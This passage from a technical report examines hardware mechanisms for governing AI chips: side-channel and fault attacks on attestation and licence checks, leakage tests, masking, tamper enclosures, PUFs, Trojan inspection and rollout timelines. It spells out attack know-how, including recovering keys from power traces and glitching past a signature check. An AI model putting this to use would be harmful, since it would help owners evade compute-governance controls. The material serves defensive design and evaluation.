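Power measurements reveal more because they give a reading at every moment of a computation. A chip draws current when its bits change, so the amount depends on the instruction and the data. Take a chip that signs its attestation reports with an elliptic-curve scheme. For each signature it picks a secret one-time number, k. A simple program goes through the bits of k, doubling a point on the curve every time and adding another point only when the bit is 1. The extra additions can show up in a power trace, which is a recording of the power over time. Someone who reads k from the trace can then calculate the private key, d. One part of the signature is s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n, where h is a hash of the message, r is the other part of the signature and n is a public constant. Rearranging gives:

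d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

A single readable trace is therefore enough, but attacking better code requires statistical analysis of many traces. To attack the AES cipher, for example, an owner predicts how the chip's power use would vary from message to message for each possible value of one key byte, then picks the value whose predictions best match the traces.

An electromagnetic probe makes similar recordings of one small region of a chip, which may help on a large accelerator. Some attacks don't need a probe. Researchers have detected differences between instructions and data using software-readable power sensors on Arm chips and GPUs, according to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025). A governed chip should therefore not give its owner detailed power readings while it is signing.

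### Why the attestation key is the main target

An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key can forge its reports. The licence check uses a public key, so it has no secret to extract. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own key pair, so that no copy of the private key exists outside the chip, and that a registry record each chip's public key and owner.

This means a stolen key can forge reports for only one registered chip, so hiding 10,000 chips would take 10,000 keys. If each extraction took an hour, ten benches running continuously could extract them all in about six weeks. Recording a chip's power consumption doesn't necessarily damage it, so an inspector might find nothing wrong afterwards.

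### How a fault skips a licence check

In the version for existing chips, the decision to accept a licence may come down to one line of firmware:

```
if (!signature_ok(lic)) return REFUSED;
allowance += lic->amount;
```

Lowering the supply voltage for a few billionths of a second slows the chip's gates, and a register may then store a value before the correct one has arrived. If this happens while the processor is deciding whether to return, the processor may continue to the next line and add the allowance. The owner needs no key and can submit random bytes as the signature. Laser pulses, electromagnetic pulses and irregular clock signals can have similar effects.

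The owner can also keep trying. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the bench makes ten attempts a second. Success then takes less than two minutes on average. If the firmware checks the signature twice, with a random delay in between, and the two faults are independent, the odds fall to one in a million and the average time rises to about 28 hours. A third check would raise it to about three years. The times with repeated checks would be shorter if one long disturbance can defeat several checks.

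Firmware can also represent "accepted" by a long, irregular number instead of 1, so that flipping one bit doesn't turn a refusal into an acceptance. Engineers need to inspect the compiled program, because a compiler may delete a second check as redundant.

Sensors provide another defence. Petrie suggests glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance when they notice a disturbance, so that the owner loses any licence already installed. These detectors must not be too sensitive. If each chip had one false alarm a year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 27 a day, and each could interrupt a training run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest filtering the power supply to the memory that stores keys and licences.

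Faults can also expose keys. In some signature schemes, a correct and a faulty signature on the same message together reveal the private key, so well-designed firmware checks each signature before releasing it.

### The standard leakage test

Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) is the usual way to look for leaks in power or electromagnetic traces. Engineers record one group of traces while the chip processes a fixed input and another while it processes random inputs. If the chip leaks nothing about its data, the average power at any given moment should be the same in both groups. For each moment they calculate Welch's t statistic, which Schneider (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, sets out:

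t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. The test raises an alarm if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5.

Suppose the averages differ by 0.02 standard deviations, and both groups have n traces and the same spread. Then t = 0.02 × √(n/2). Setting t to 4.5 gives n = 2 × (4.5/0.02)² = 101,250 traces per group. Even then the test would miss the leak about half the time, because noise moves t up or down by about 1. Detecting a leak half as large takes four times as many traces.

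False alarms are also possible. Even without a leak, t would fall outside the limits at about seven points in a million-point trace. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) therefore fail a device only if t falls outside the limits at the same moment in two independent sets of traces.

*Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) applies the test to a post-quantum encryption scheme, with traces collected in stages of 5,000. The t value exceeded 4.5 for the unprotected multiplication but peaked at 3.57 for the protected one and 3.32 for protected decoding. It reached 4.36 for complete decryption, partly because those traces include unprotected steps. That could be a small leak or noise. More traces would help distinguish them, because with four times as many, the t value would roughly double for a real leak but would not grow for noise.

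### Masking and what the test can miss

The protected operations in that study use masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. *SNOW-SCA* (2024) applies the simplest version to a stream cipher, splitting a secret bit x into x₁ and x₂ such that x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the chip computes on the shares without combining them. Masking made the paper's own attack more than 1,000 times harder.

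Exclusive-or is easy to mask because the chip can process each share separately. Multiplying two secret bits, a and b, is harder because the result includes products that mix their shares. A common solution adds a fresh random bit, r:

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₂ ⊕ r)

c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ (a₂b₁ ⊕ r)

Combining c₁ and c₂ cancels the two copies of r, so the answer is correct with or without r. But if the designer forgets r, c₁ equals a₁ × b, which is always 0 when b is 0 and is 1 half the time when b is 1, so its average reveals b. An ordinary functional test would not detect the mistake.

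Masking also depends on good random numbers. *BoMaNet* (2020), which describes a masked neural network, notes that turning off the random-number generator makes the masked circuit equivalent to an unprotected one. An owner might try to turn the generator off by inducing a fault, so designers have to protect it too.

Even correct masking leaves information in the traces. Suppose a chip handles both shares of a bit at once and uses one unit of power for each share that equals 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, so the power is 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, exactly one share is 1, so the power is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so the standard test finds no difference. But the power varies only when the secret is 0. Evaluators call this difference in spread second-order leakage, and an attacker who measures it can learn the secret.

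*BoMaNet* reports that its masked design showed no first-order leakage in 2 million traces. A second-order test of the full design needed more than the million traces the researchers had time to collect, but another experiment showed clear second-order leakage with 500,000 traces.

Standaert (2017) argues in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* that simply applying the t-test is not enough to judge a masked design. The result also depends on the inputs, the probe position and the number of traces. According to *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), a pass means that the test detected no leakage in that configuration, but exploitable leakage may remain. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), who helped to develop the test, likewise write in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*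 that no standard programme can guarantee resistance to every attack.

The number of traces an owner can collect is a particular concern for a governed chip. At 100 signatures a second, an owner could collect the 202,500 traces from the worked example in 34 minutes, and over 8 million in a day. Limiting the chip to one signature a minute would increase the time for the worked example to about 140 days, if cutting the power doesn't reset the limit. Owners could use other chips to learn what the leakage looks like, but they couldn't pool traces across chips to average away the noise, because each chip has a different key.

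### Constant-time code as a pass-or-fail check

Constant-time code avoids branches, memory addresses and variable-time arithmetic that depend on secrets. A constant-time version of the licence comparison always reads all 16 bytes:

```
uint8_t diff = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
  diff |= code[i] ^ expected[i];
if (diff != 0) return REFUSED;
```

This removes the timing leak but leaves a single decision that a fault could skip, so the firmware also needs redundant checks. *DALC-CT* warns that a compiler can reintroduce timing differences that the programmer removed.

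In the Ada/SPARK study, the prover did not check timing, so Philipp also required the coding agent to pass constant-time checks by two existing tools, TIMECOP and dudect. TIMECOP marks the secret as uninitialised memory, runs the program and reports any branch or memory address that depends on the secret. Dudect times the code on different classes of input and applies a t-test to the results.

The gate covered AES, two elliptic-curve schemes and two post-quantum key exchanges. Philipp's table lists no constant-time check for ML-DSA, XMSS or LMS, the post-quantum signature schemes. A chip that had to sign attestations with ML-DSA after quantum computers broke elliptic-curve cryptography would need a constant-time check for ML-DSA.

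Philipp describes the results as validated, not proven, because the tools check only the code paths that the tests run and the timing on the machine used. Other inputs, another compiler or a different processor could reveal a leak. Neither tool measures power use, which can leak secrets even when code always takes the same time. People should also approve the list of secrets, since an agent could pass TIMECOP by failing to mark a key as secret. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), a study of proposed post-quantum signatures, cites tools that go further, such as Binsec/Rel, which analyses the compiled program symbolically.

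### Deep learning as an evaluator's attack

A neural network can learn to combine many points in a trace, including the shares of a masked secret, without an engineer specifying which points matter. *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets* (Gammell and Roy, August 2026) showed that a standard transformer, the architecture behind language models, can recover a full AES key this way. Many earlier attacks targeted one byte and kept only about 1 per cent of each trace, around the moment when an expert expected a leak. To find unexpected leaks, a designer has to search the whole trace.

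The program cuts a side-channel trace into short patches, which a transformer processes much as it would words. The transformer estimates the probability of each possible value for each of the 16 target bytes, all at once. If one trace isn't enough, the attacker combines the estimates from several.

The transformer needed an average of 1.01 traces to recover each of 14 key bytes on a public set of traces from AES with first-order masking and a fixed key. The better of two network types in an earlier study needed 5.6 on average and 20 for the hardest byte. When the key varied during training, the averages were 1.001 and 1.4, respectively. Training took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics card. The comparison is loose because Gammell and Roy did not match the computing budgets. Even so, an attack that usually works with one trace makes a limit on the number of signatures almost useless.

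But these were easy targets. The traces came from a small 8-bit chip, while AI accelerators draw hundreds of watts and run far more operations at once. This extra activity could obscure the signing operation in a power trace, although an owner might idle the rest of the chip while it signs. Gammell and Roy also tested only AES with first-order masking. Attestation normally uses a signature scheme, and the evidence on those schemes is older. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes networks that handle misaligned traces of elliptic-curve cryptography.

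The network also has to train on traces for which the attacker knows the secret. An evaluator can ask the manufacturer for test chips with known keys, but an owner can't choose the attestation key on a chip that generates its own. If the same circuit signs attestations and checks licences, the owner may be able to train on licence checks instead, because each one supplies a trace of similar arithmetic on public numbers. Using separate circuits would remove that source of traces but take up more chip area.

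An evaluator can treat a successful attack as decisive. It is also more informative to designers than a high t value because it shows that someone can recover the key. If the attack fails, the evidence is much weaker, since a better network or more traces might succeed.

Agents can now run much of the evaluation. *SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025; latest revision September 2026) gave an agent 155 expert documents and a set of analysis tools. From one instruction, the agent runs the timing and power tests in the international standard ISO/IEC 17825 and reports a verdict with the relevant clause and numbers. On 13 sets of real traces from smart cards, microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips, it succeeded in 87.7 to 94.6 per cent of cases, depending on the language model, while a plain agent never succeeded. It took 253 seconds on average. This could save experts a great deal of routine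 work, but a correct verdict still has the limits of the tests that the standard requires.

### Predicting leaks before manufacture

Fixing a leak found on a finished chip is expensive if it requires new circuits. Engineers can simulate a design's power use before manufacture, but simulating enough inputs takes a long time. Machine-learning tools try to predict from the design which parts will leak. *SCAR* (2023), an early example, worked on designs at the register-transfer level (RTL). *POLARIS* (2025) used machine learning to choose which gates to mask.

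*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes NetlistWhisperer, a tool that applies several fine-tuned GPT models to a netlist, the list of a circuit's gates and connections. Each model predicts the leakage-test result for each connection, and the tool combines the predictions by vote. It then generates a masked version of the circuit.

The voting is meant to deal with the rarity of leaky connections. Suppose 50 connections out of 10,000 leak. A tool that calls every connection safe is 99.5 per cent accurate but finds no leaks. A better tool might find 45 of the 50 and raise false alarms on 1 per cent of the others. The designers would then mask about 145 connections, about 100 of them unnecessarily, and leave five leaks in place. The unnecessary masking wastes a little chip area, but a missed leak might reveal the key.

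Masking only the parts of a design that a model flags is risky. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* describes earlier attacks on designs that masked only some steps of the number theoretic transform, a central calculation in post-quantum cryptography. One of those studies used simulated traces, so it is weaker evidence about real chips. Leakage prediction seems best suited to finding problems early and comparing designs. The circuit that holds an attestation key is small enough for designers to mask every part that handles the key.

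### Language models that write protected code

*SCAR* (2023) also used a small language model, Falcon-7B, to add masking to cryptographic circuits. Current systems handle larger tasks. *LLM4PQC* (Perera, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts reference C code for post-quantum cryptography into a form that tools can turn into circuits, then checks the resulting RTL. According to *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, the prompts require constant-time execution, and an extension of the system produces accelerators that resist side-channel attacks. Requiring constant-time execution in a prompt is not evidence that the circuit achieves it, so the output needs the same tests as a human-written circuit.

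In *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues give the most detailed record of an agent building cryptographic hardware. Over six months, they used Claude Code to design an accelerator with on-chip key storage and get it working on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reprogram. Of the 232 tasks they logged, 71.6 per cent succeeded. The success rate was 77 to 85 per cent for documentation, supporting software and research, but 53 per cent for turning the RTL into a working layout and 50 per cent for bringing up the hardware.

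Park and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent could observe. It did well when the evidence was in a file it could read and poorly when the evidence existed only in the physical device. In ten cases it gave a confident diagnosis that was wrong. Power leakage also exists only in the physical device, so an agent asked to repair a leak from the RTL alone would lack most of the evidence it needs. Giving it the traces and t values after each change should help. Park and colleagues say their accelerator ties keys to one device, but they don't claim it resists side-channel attacks.

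The ML-DSA signature scheme repeatedly generates candidate signatures and rejects unsuitable ones, partly because those could reveal information about the private key. In one ML-DSA accelerator, the worst bug was that the circuit decided whether to accept each candidate before checking the last one or two numbers in each part. The accelerator still passed all its published test values, and the bug appeared only on the fifth candidate for certain messages. Randomised comparison with a reference program exposed it, and the corrected design then produced 301,343 signatures without an error. An owner might try to cause the same failure in a correct attestation chip by using a fault to skip the rejection step.

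### Proving that masking works

Formal tools can check masking far more reliably than a language model. They usually model an attacker who can read any one wire in the circuit, and they try to prove that the probability distribution of each wire's values does not depend on the secret. In the multiplication example, the tool would reject the version without r because c₁ depends on b. Stricter attacker models also include the brief, unintended values that appear while signals settle. A coding agent could propose masked circuits and revise them until one passes, as agents already do with RTL assertions.

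Size is the main obstacle to verifying masked designs. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) reports that evaluations typically use building blocks of under 5,000 gates. The largest exact proof it lists for a design that runs over many clock cycles covers masked AES software on Ibex, a small RISC-V processor that OpenTitan uses. Nobody had applied the tools that handle many cycles to this type of masking in large post-quantum circuits. *aLEAKator* (2025) reports that earlier software verifiers handled only small programs, used a simpler model of leakage or relied on a separately verified contract for the processor. The new tool verified a complete masked AES program on several processors.

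Two blocks that are each proven safe can still leak when one feeds the other. Circuits in which a controller chooses the next operation are also hard to verify. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) notes that existing tools consider sequences of operations that such a circuit cannot perform, which can produce false alarms.

VERICA, which the same paper describes, analyses leakage and faults together. Engineers could also use an ordinary model checker to prove that the licence block keeps the gate shut without a licence, even if any one register bit can flip at any time. A design that stores two copies of the allowance and opens the gate only when they agree should pass this test. The proof would not cover an owner who flips bits in both copies, so somebody has to decide how many simultaneous faults are realistic.

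### What needs a real chip and a measuring bench

| Step | What engineers need |
|---|---|
| Check for branches and addresses that depend on secrets | The compiled program and a computer |
| Measure timing | The processor that will run the code |
| Predict leaks or prove masking | The RTL or netlist |
| Measure leakage for the first time | An FPGA prototype, a probe and an oscilloscope |
| Run the final leakage tests and key-extraction attacks | The manufactured chip and the same equipment |
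| Test resistance to faults | The manufactured chip and equipment that can disturb it at precise moments |

An FPGA prototype can expose mistakes in the masking, but its wiring and power supply differ from those of the final chip. Annamalai and Kulkarni (2026) had a language-model agent run power evaluations of a 161,000-gate AES circuit on an FPGA board, so agents can already operate at least some bench equipment. People still have to prepare the chip and position the probes.

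Fault tests can take much longer than leakage tests. For example, testing every combination of 1,000 moments, 20 durations and 20 voltages ten times would take 4 million attempts, or nearly five days at ten a second. A laser also has to hit the right spot, and repeating those tests at 10,000 positions would take more than a century. Engineers therefore have to choose which settings and positions to test. An agent that knows the layout and has seen the earlier results might choose better than a fixed search, but it would still have to wait for the chip to restart after every crash.

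## Tamper protection, manufacture and the timetable

Even if the licence firmware is proved correct, an owner could still drill into the chip, or the factory could build a different circuit from the one its designers sent. Countering these threats requires enclosures, inspections and tests on finished hardware. AI tools help less here because much of the evidence exists only in physical objects. The physical work also takes up much of the timetable, so a governed chip would take years to arrive even if AI agents could verify its design overnight.

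### Enclosures that detect tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves marks that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive one, such as the one in the flexHEG design, wipes the keys or disables the chip during the break-in. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose starting with tamper evidence, which probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Tamper evidence suits agreements that allow inspections and can tolerate some delay in discovering a breach.

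Responsive designs usually surround the device with a fine conductor, laid out as a mesh or a winding track, and continuously measure its resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the conductor changes the reading. Other sensors detect radiation, laser light, unusual voltages and rapid changes in temperature. All of them have to keep working while the device is unplugged, so they need a battery. The design has to treat a flat battery as an intrusion, or an owner could wait for it to run down.

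Wiping the keys is enough to protect a secret, but preventing further use of the chip means breaking it. Engineers could add a charged capacitor to an existing board to send a destructive surge into the chip. Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes permanently, could break the chip in thousands of places at once, but they would have to be part of a new chip design.

Existing enclosures of this type mostly protect small cryptographic processors. An AI chip is much harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, while a barrier around both has to let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that releases its heat at the enclosure wall.

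A larger enclosure, such as a whole rack, is quicker to design because it can follow standard dimensions and needs less fitting to each type of chip. But repairs become a problem. Suppose each accelerator in a rack of 72 has a 5 per cent chance of failing within a year. The chance that all 72 last the year is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5 per cent, so the rack would need spare chips or supervised repairs. An intruder who opened the enclosure would also reach all 72 chips at once.

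At the largest scale, the enclosure is the data centre itself. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe how inspectors could check the hardware once and then rely on cameras, acoustic sensors and occasional return visits. The chips could also answer a signed challenge every few seconds, which would leave an owner little time to disconnect one and modify it. These measures reveal little about the owner's work, and nuclear inspectors already use many of them. The measures depend on access to the building, so they can't protect a smuggled chip.

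It is hard to say how good the best enclosures are, partly because their makers publish little about their defences. FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware, has four levels, and Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale at the highest level in April 2025. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM product. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is difficult to estimate. A governance scheme needs that figure most, because it determines whether unlocking 10,000 chips is practical.

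### Keys from physical variation

A battery-powered enclosure protects a key that is always in memory. A physical unclonable function (PUF) can remove the need to store the key. It is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody knows how to reproduce. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) explains that the circuit measures these differences on demand, so its response exists only while the device is running.

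One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When a cell receives power, slight differences between its transistors tip it towards 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way each time. The chip turns the pattern into a key, but the pattern is noisy. If each bit of a 256-bit key had a 1 per cent chance of flipping, only about 8 per cent of readings would give the right key. The chip therefore stores correction data, which lets it repair a few errors without revealing the key.

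An enclosure can work the same way. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes an envelope with two layers of electrodes between two layers of shielding. The device measures the capacitance between the electrodes and derives its key from the results. A hole alters some of those values, so the device can no longer produce the key. This protection needs no battery when the device is switched off. Designers have to set the error correction so that it absorbs the effects of temperature but not the effect of a small hole.

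In a governed chip, the envelope would most obviously protect the attestation key, which signs the chip's reports. An owner who cut the envelope open would destroy the key. Leading vendors already sell PUF circuits that designers can add to a chip, according to *PUFBind* (2025), but an envelope that could fit an AI accelerator and let out enough heat would be a new product.

PUFs also have limits. Petrie and Aarne note that producing the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds, so an enclosure may need both a PUF and a sensor. The key also has to pass through ordinary circuits whenever the chip uses it, where it needs the same protection against power measurements as any other key. Losing the key doesn't necessarily stop a chip from computing. Designers could encrypt the firmware with it, but one leaked copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer,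 would then be enough for the owner to restart every chip.

### Breaking samples to test them

Engineers can calculate whether a mesh is fine enough to detect a drill of a given width, but they can't list every tool an intruder might use. So they need a red team, specialists who try to defeat the protection and usually destroy samples doing it. In 2025, academic researchers used physical attacks to defeat protections on confidential-computing servers.

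A failed attack is only limited evidence that an enclosure is secure. Suppose a red team tries one method on 30 enclosures and fails every time. A method that works on one enclosure in ten would fail on all 30 about 4 per cent of the time, so the test can barely rule out a success rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, an owner with 10,000 chips might unlock 1,000 of them. The result also applies only to that method as used by that team.

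Most trials could use a cheap heater in place of the AI chip. Agents could propose mesh layouts, simulate the heat flow and sort the sensor readings, but people would still have to build, attack and replace each sample. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders for each new flaw, and they think open testing could find flaws that even the United States and China would miss. Publishing the designs would also help attackers, but that seems acceptable for a scheme that rival states have to trust, since neither is likely to accept an enclosure whose defences only the other understands.

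### Comparing a finished chip with its design

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Someone at the factory, or someone who intercepts the design files on the way there, could alter a few gates so that a licence block stays open after a particular input. Proofs about the original design would still be correct, but they would not apply to the altered chip.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find such changes. A red team created ten differences between each of four real chips and its design file, affecting 40 of about 3.4 million cells in total. A cell is a ready-made building block, such as a single logic gate. The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, joined the pictures and lined them up with the design file. Software then compared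 each cell with others of the same type.

| Chip generation | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The false alarms are manageable, since a person can check about 550 suspicious cells far more easily than 3.4 million. The misses on the newest chip are more worrying because AI accelerators use much smaller features. Dirt is one reason for the difficulty, since a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, according to *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, an account from the Bochum research centre CASA.

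In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method. They located the vertical connections in each cell and averaged many examples of every cell type, which removed much of the noise. Their software found all the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. They also found that some cells with different functions look alike in these images, so better software alone may not catch every substitution. Designers can identify those cells beforehand and avoid them in security-critical circuits, with little increase in area or loss of speed. The study covers only swaps between standard cells, and a factory with full control of its process could make subtler changes.

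### Where machine learning helps with imaging

*EVHA* (2022) proposed a computer-vision system that looks for added, deleted or changed cells in electron-microscope images. Such software can spare people a lot of tedious comparison, but imaging takes most of the time. The four chips needed 146 hours of imaging and 14 hours of analysis, so even a neural network that did the analysis instantly would shorten the whole job by less than 10 per cent.

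Machine learning could save more time by making poor images usable. A microscope works faster when it spends less time on each point, but its images are noisier. Puschner and colleagues suggest using machine learning on low-quality images, although Dorschel and colleagues achieved their improvement with conventional image processing.

Chips can also be checked for Trojans without slicing them. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) trained a network on images of the magnetic fields around working chips, where an extra circuit may show up as an unusual current. It used reprogrammable chips in place of chips manufactured with Trojans. The results are weak evidence that the method would work on a dense accelerator, where a few altered gates would carry a tiny share of the current.

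### How many chips to inspect

Electron-microscope inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must infer the condition of the rest. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* points out that a factory could pay for a second set of masks and alter only part of a batch. X-rays can leave a chip intact, but at the necessary resolution they have so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image a leading-edge chip, or to prove that two such chips are identical.

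Random sampling can still catch large-scale cheating. If a share f of the chips contains a Trojan and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a state buys a million chips and the factory has altered 10,000 of them, the scale of misuse Petrie wants to prevent. Then f, the altered share, is 1 per cent, and inspectors need to sample 299 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided they recognise every Trojan in the chips they sample.

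The size of the circuit determines whether this is practical. Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to image slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an H100, which covers 814 square millimetres, and over a thousand years to image 299. A guarantee processor of five square millimetres would take about eight days, so 299 would take one microscope a little over six years, or ten microscopes about eight months. The H100's smaller features would widen the gap.

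This is a strong argument for putting the governance functions in a small, separate processor made with an older process. But Harack and colleagues warn that a chip simple enough to inspect is likely to be slower, which matters for a processor that has to check network traffic at full speed. Licence blocks scattered across an accelerator add no slow component, but inspectors would have to examine much of the chip to be sure that nothing bypasses them.

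Sampling doesn't help if a single altered chip can do the damage, for example by giving an outsider access to a whole cluster's unencrypted data. Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to rely less on inspection. Engineers could buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. They could also run the checks on FPGAs, whose regular structure may make changes easier to spot.

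Before a chip layout goes to the factory, designers can make it harder to alter. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams defended 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. This work suits coding agents because attackers and defenders both work on design files, and software can score each attempt.

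### From specification to installed chips

Agents speed up the early steps of a chip project more than the late ones. The table lists the design and manufacturing steps in the order Zheng and colleagues give, then adds the steps a governed chip needs after that.

| Step | Where agents can save time | What the project still waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Drafting rules and looking for gaps | Agreement among people, perhaps among states |
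| RTL and firmware | Writing, testing and proving | Review of the specification and assumptions |
| Gates and physical layout | Running tools and fixing errors | Long computer runs |
| Final checks and tape-out | Reading reports and repeating checks | The manufacturer's approval |
| Fabrication | Very little | The factory |
| Tests on finished chips | Writing tests and analysing results | Working chips and measurements |
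| Leakage, fault and tamper tests | Planning trials and analysing traces | Measuring benches and samples to destroy |
| Certification | Preparing documents | An outside laboratory |
| Deployment | Very little | Production, installation and the retirement of old chips |

Some of this work can overlap. Engineers can load the RTL into an FPGA prototype and develop firmware while the factory makes the chip, and they can test an enclosure even earlier, with a heater in place of the chip. But nobody can certify the finished chip's resistance to faults until it comes back from the factory.

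If the tests reveal a flaw in the circuits, the designers have to correct it and send the chip for manufacture again, a costly step called a re-spin. For a licence block, AI verification may save the most time here, because catching one flaw before tape-out can avoid a second round of manufacture and measurement.

### Published development times

The published estimates are rough because Nvidia doesn't disclose its design schedules and nobody has yet built a complete governance mechanism of this kind for an AI accelerator.

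| Approach | Development | Time to spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres (Petrie and Aarne) | 1–3 years | No estimate | No estimate |
| FlexHEG by firmware update or retrofitted parts, if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) | Included in total | Included in total | 2–4 years |
| FlexHEG built into new accelerators (Petrie and Aarne) | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
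| On-chip metering (Aarne and colleagues, as Ansari reports) | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |

Petrie and Aarne get the range of 3.7 to 7.9 years by adding two figures. The first is their guess that chip makers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. The second is an estimate, based on work by Epoch AI, of how long an old generation of chips stays useful for frontier development after a new one goes on sale. The range counts from when the manufacturer begins active work, so it excludes time spent passing a law or negotiating a treaty.

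The replacement estimate relies on rapid growth. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. If all the growth came from governed chips, the older chips would provide about 11 per cent of the total computing power after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. If the doubling time rose to 20 months, it would take twice as long to reach those shares. The old chips would still work, and 4 per cent of a very large stock could be far more than 10,000 chips.

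Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They estimate that a project starting at the end of 2026 would finish a retrofit between late 2028 and late 2030, and that governed chips would displace older ones between 2030 and 2034. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that research on these mechanisms can't wait until a government needs them.

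The labour is modest by comparison. Petrie and Aarne's estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, most of it design and programming that agents could speed up. They allow 2 to 10 person-years for the enclosure, 12 to 44 for studying existing network cards and designing an open guarantee processor, and about 24 for software that records what a cluster computes. Automatic checks on those records would take another 4 to 14 or more. The enclosure has the smallest upper estimate, but with very fast agents it could become the bottleneck.

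### How much AI could shorten the timetable

If AI speeds up one part of a project, the rest limits the overall gain. Engineers usually express this with Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project that becomes faster and s is how many times faster it becomes. Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes 60 to 70 per cent of a chip's development cost and schedule. With p at 65 per cent and a tenfold gain in verification, the result is:

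1 / (0.35 + 0.065) = 2.4

Even if verification were instant, the overall speedup would be at most 1/0.35, or about 2.9. If p is 60 per cent, the tenfold gain gives an overall speedup of 2.2, and the limit is 2.5. If p is 70 per cent, the speedup is 2.7 and the limit is 3.3.

The formula treats p as a share of calendar time. It assumes that each step follows the last and that everything outside verification takes as long as before. At their peak, chip teams average more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers, and the designers spend half their time on verification. Verification therefore takes up about 77 per cent of the labour, but the two groups work in parallel, so saving labour may not bring tape-out forward by as much.

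Fabrication time can also make p, the share of project time that AI speeds up, smaller than it looks. Suppose a three-year project includes one year of fabrication and measurement, and verification takes 65 per cent of the other two years. Verification then takes 43 per cent of the full three years, and making it ten times faster speeds up the project only 1.6 times.

The limit of 2.9 applies only to faster verification. AI also helps to write RTL and firmware, so its total effect might be larger. If verification took 65 per cent of a project and became ten times faster, and design took 20 per cent and became three times faster, the total speed-up would be about 3.6. Avoiding a re-spin would save further time that the formula leaves out.

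Replacing installed chips is the larger obstacle for integrated designs. Even if development took no time, the old chips would take 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for development, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If AI made development 2.4 times faster, it would take five to 20 months and the total would fall to 3.1 to 5.6 years, a speed-up of only 1.2 to 1.4 times. Better verification tools can't shorten the replacement time, but larger factories or a programme to buy back old chips might.

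### Why firmware avoids much of the delay

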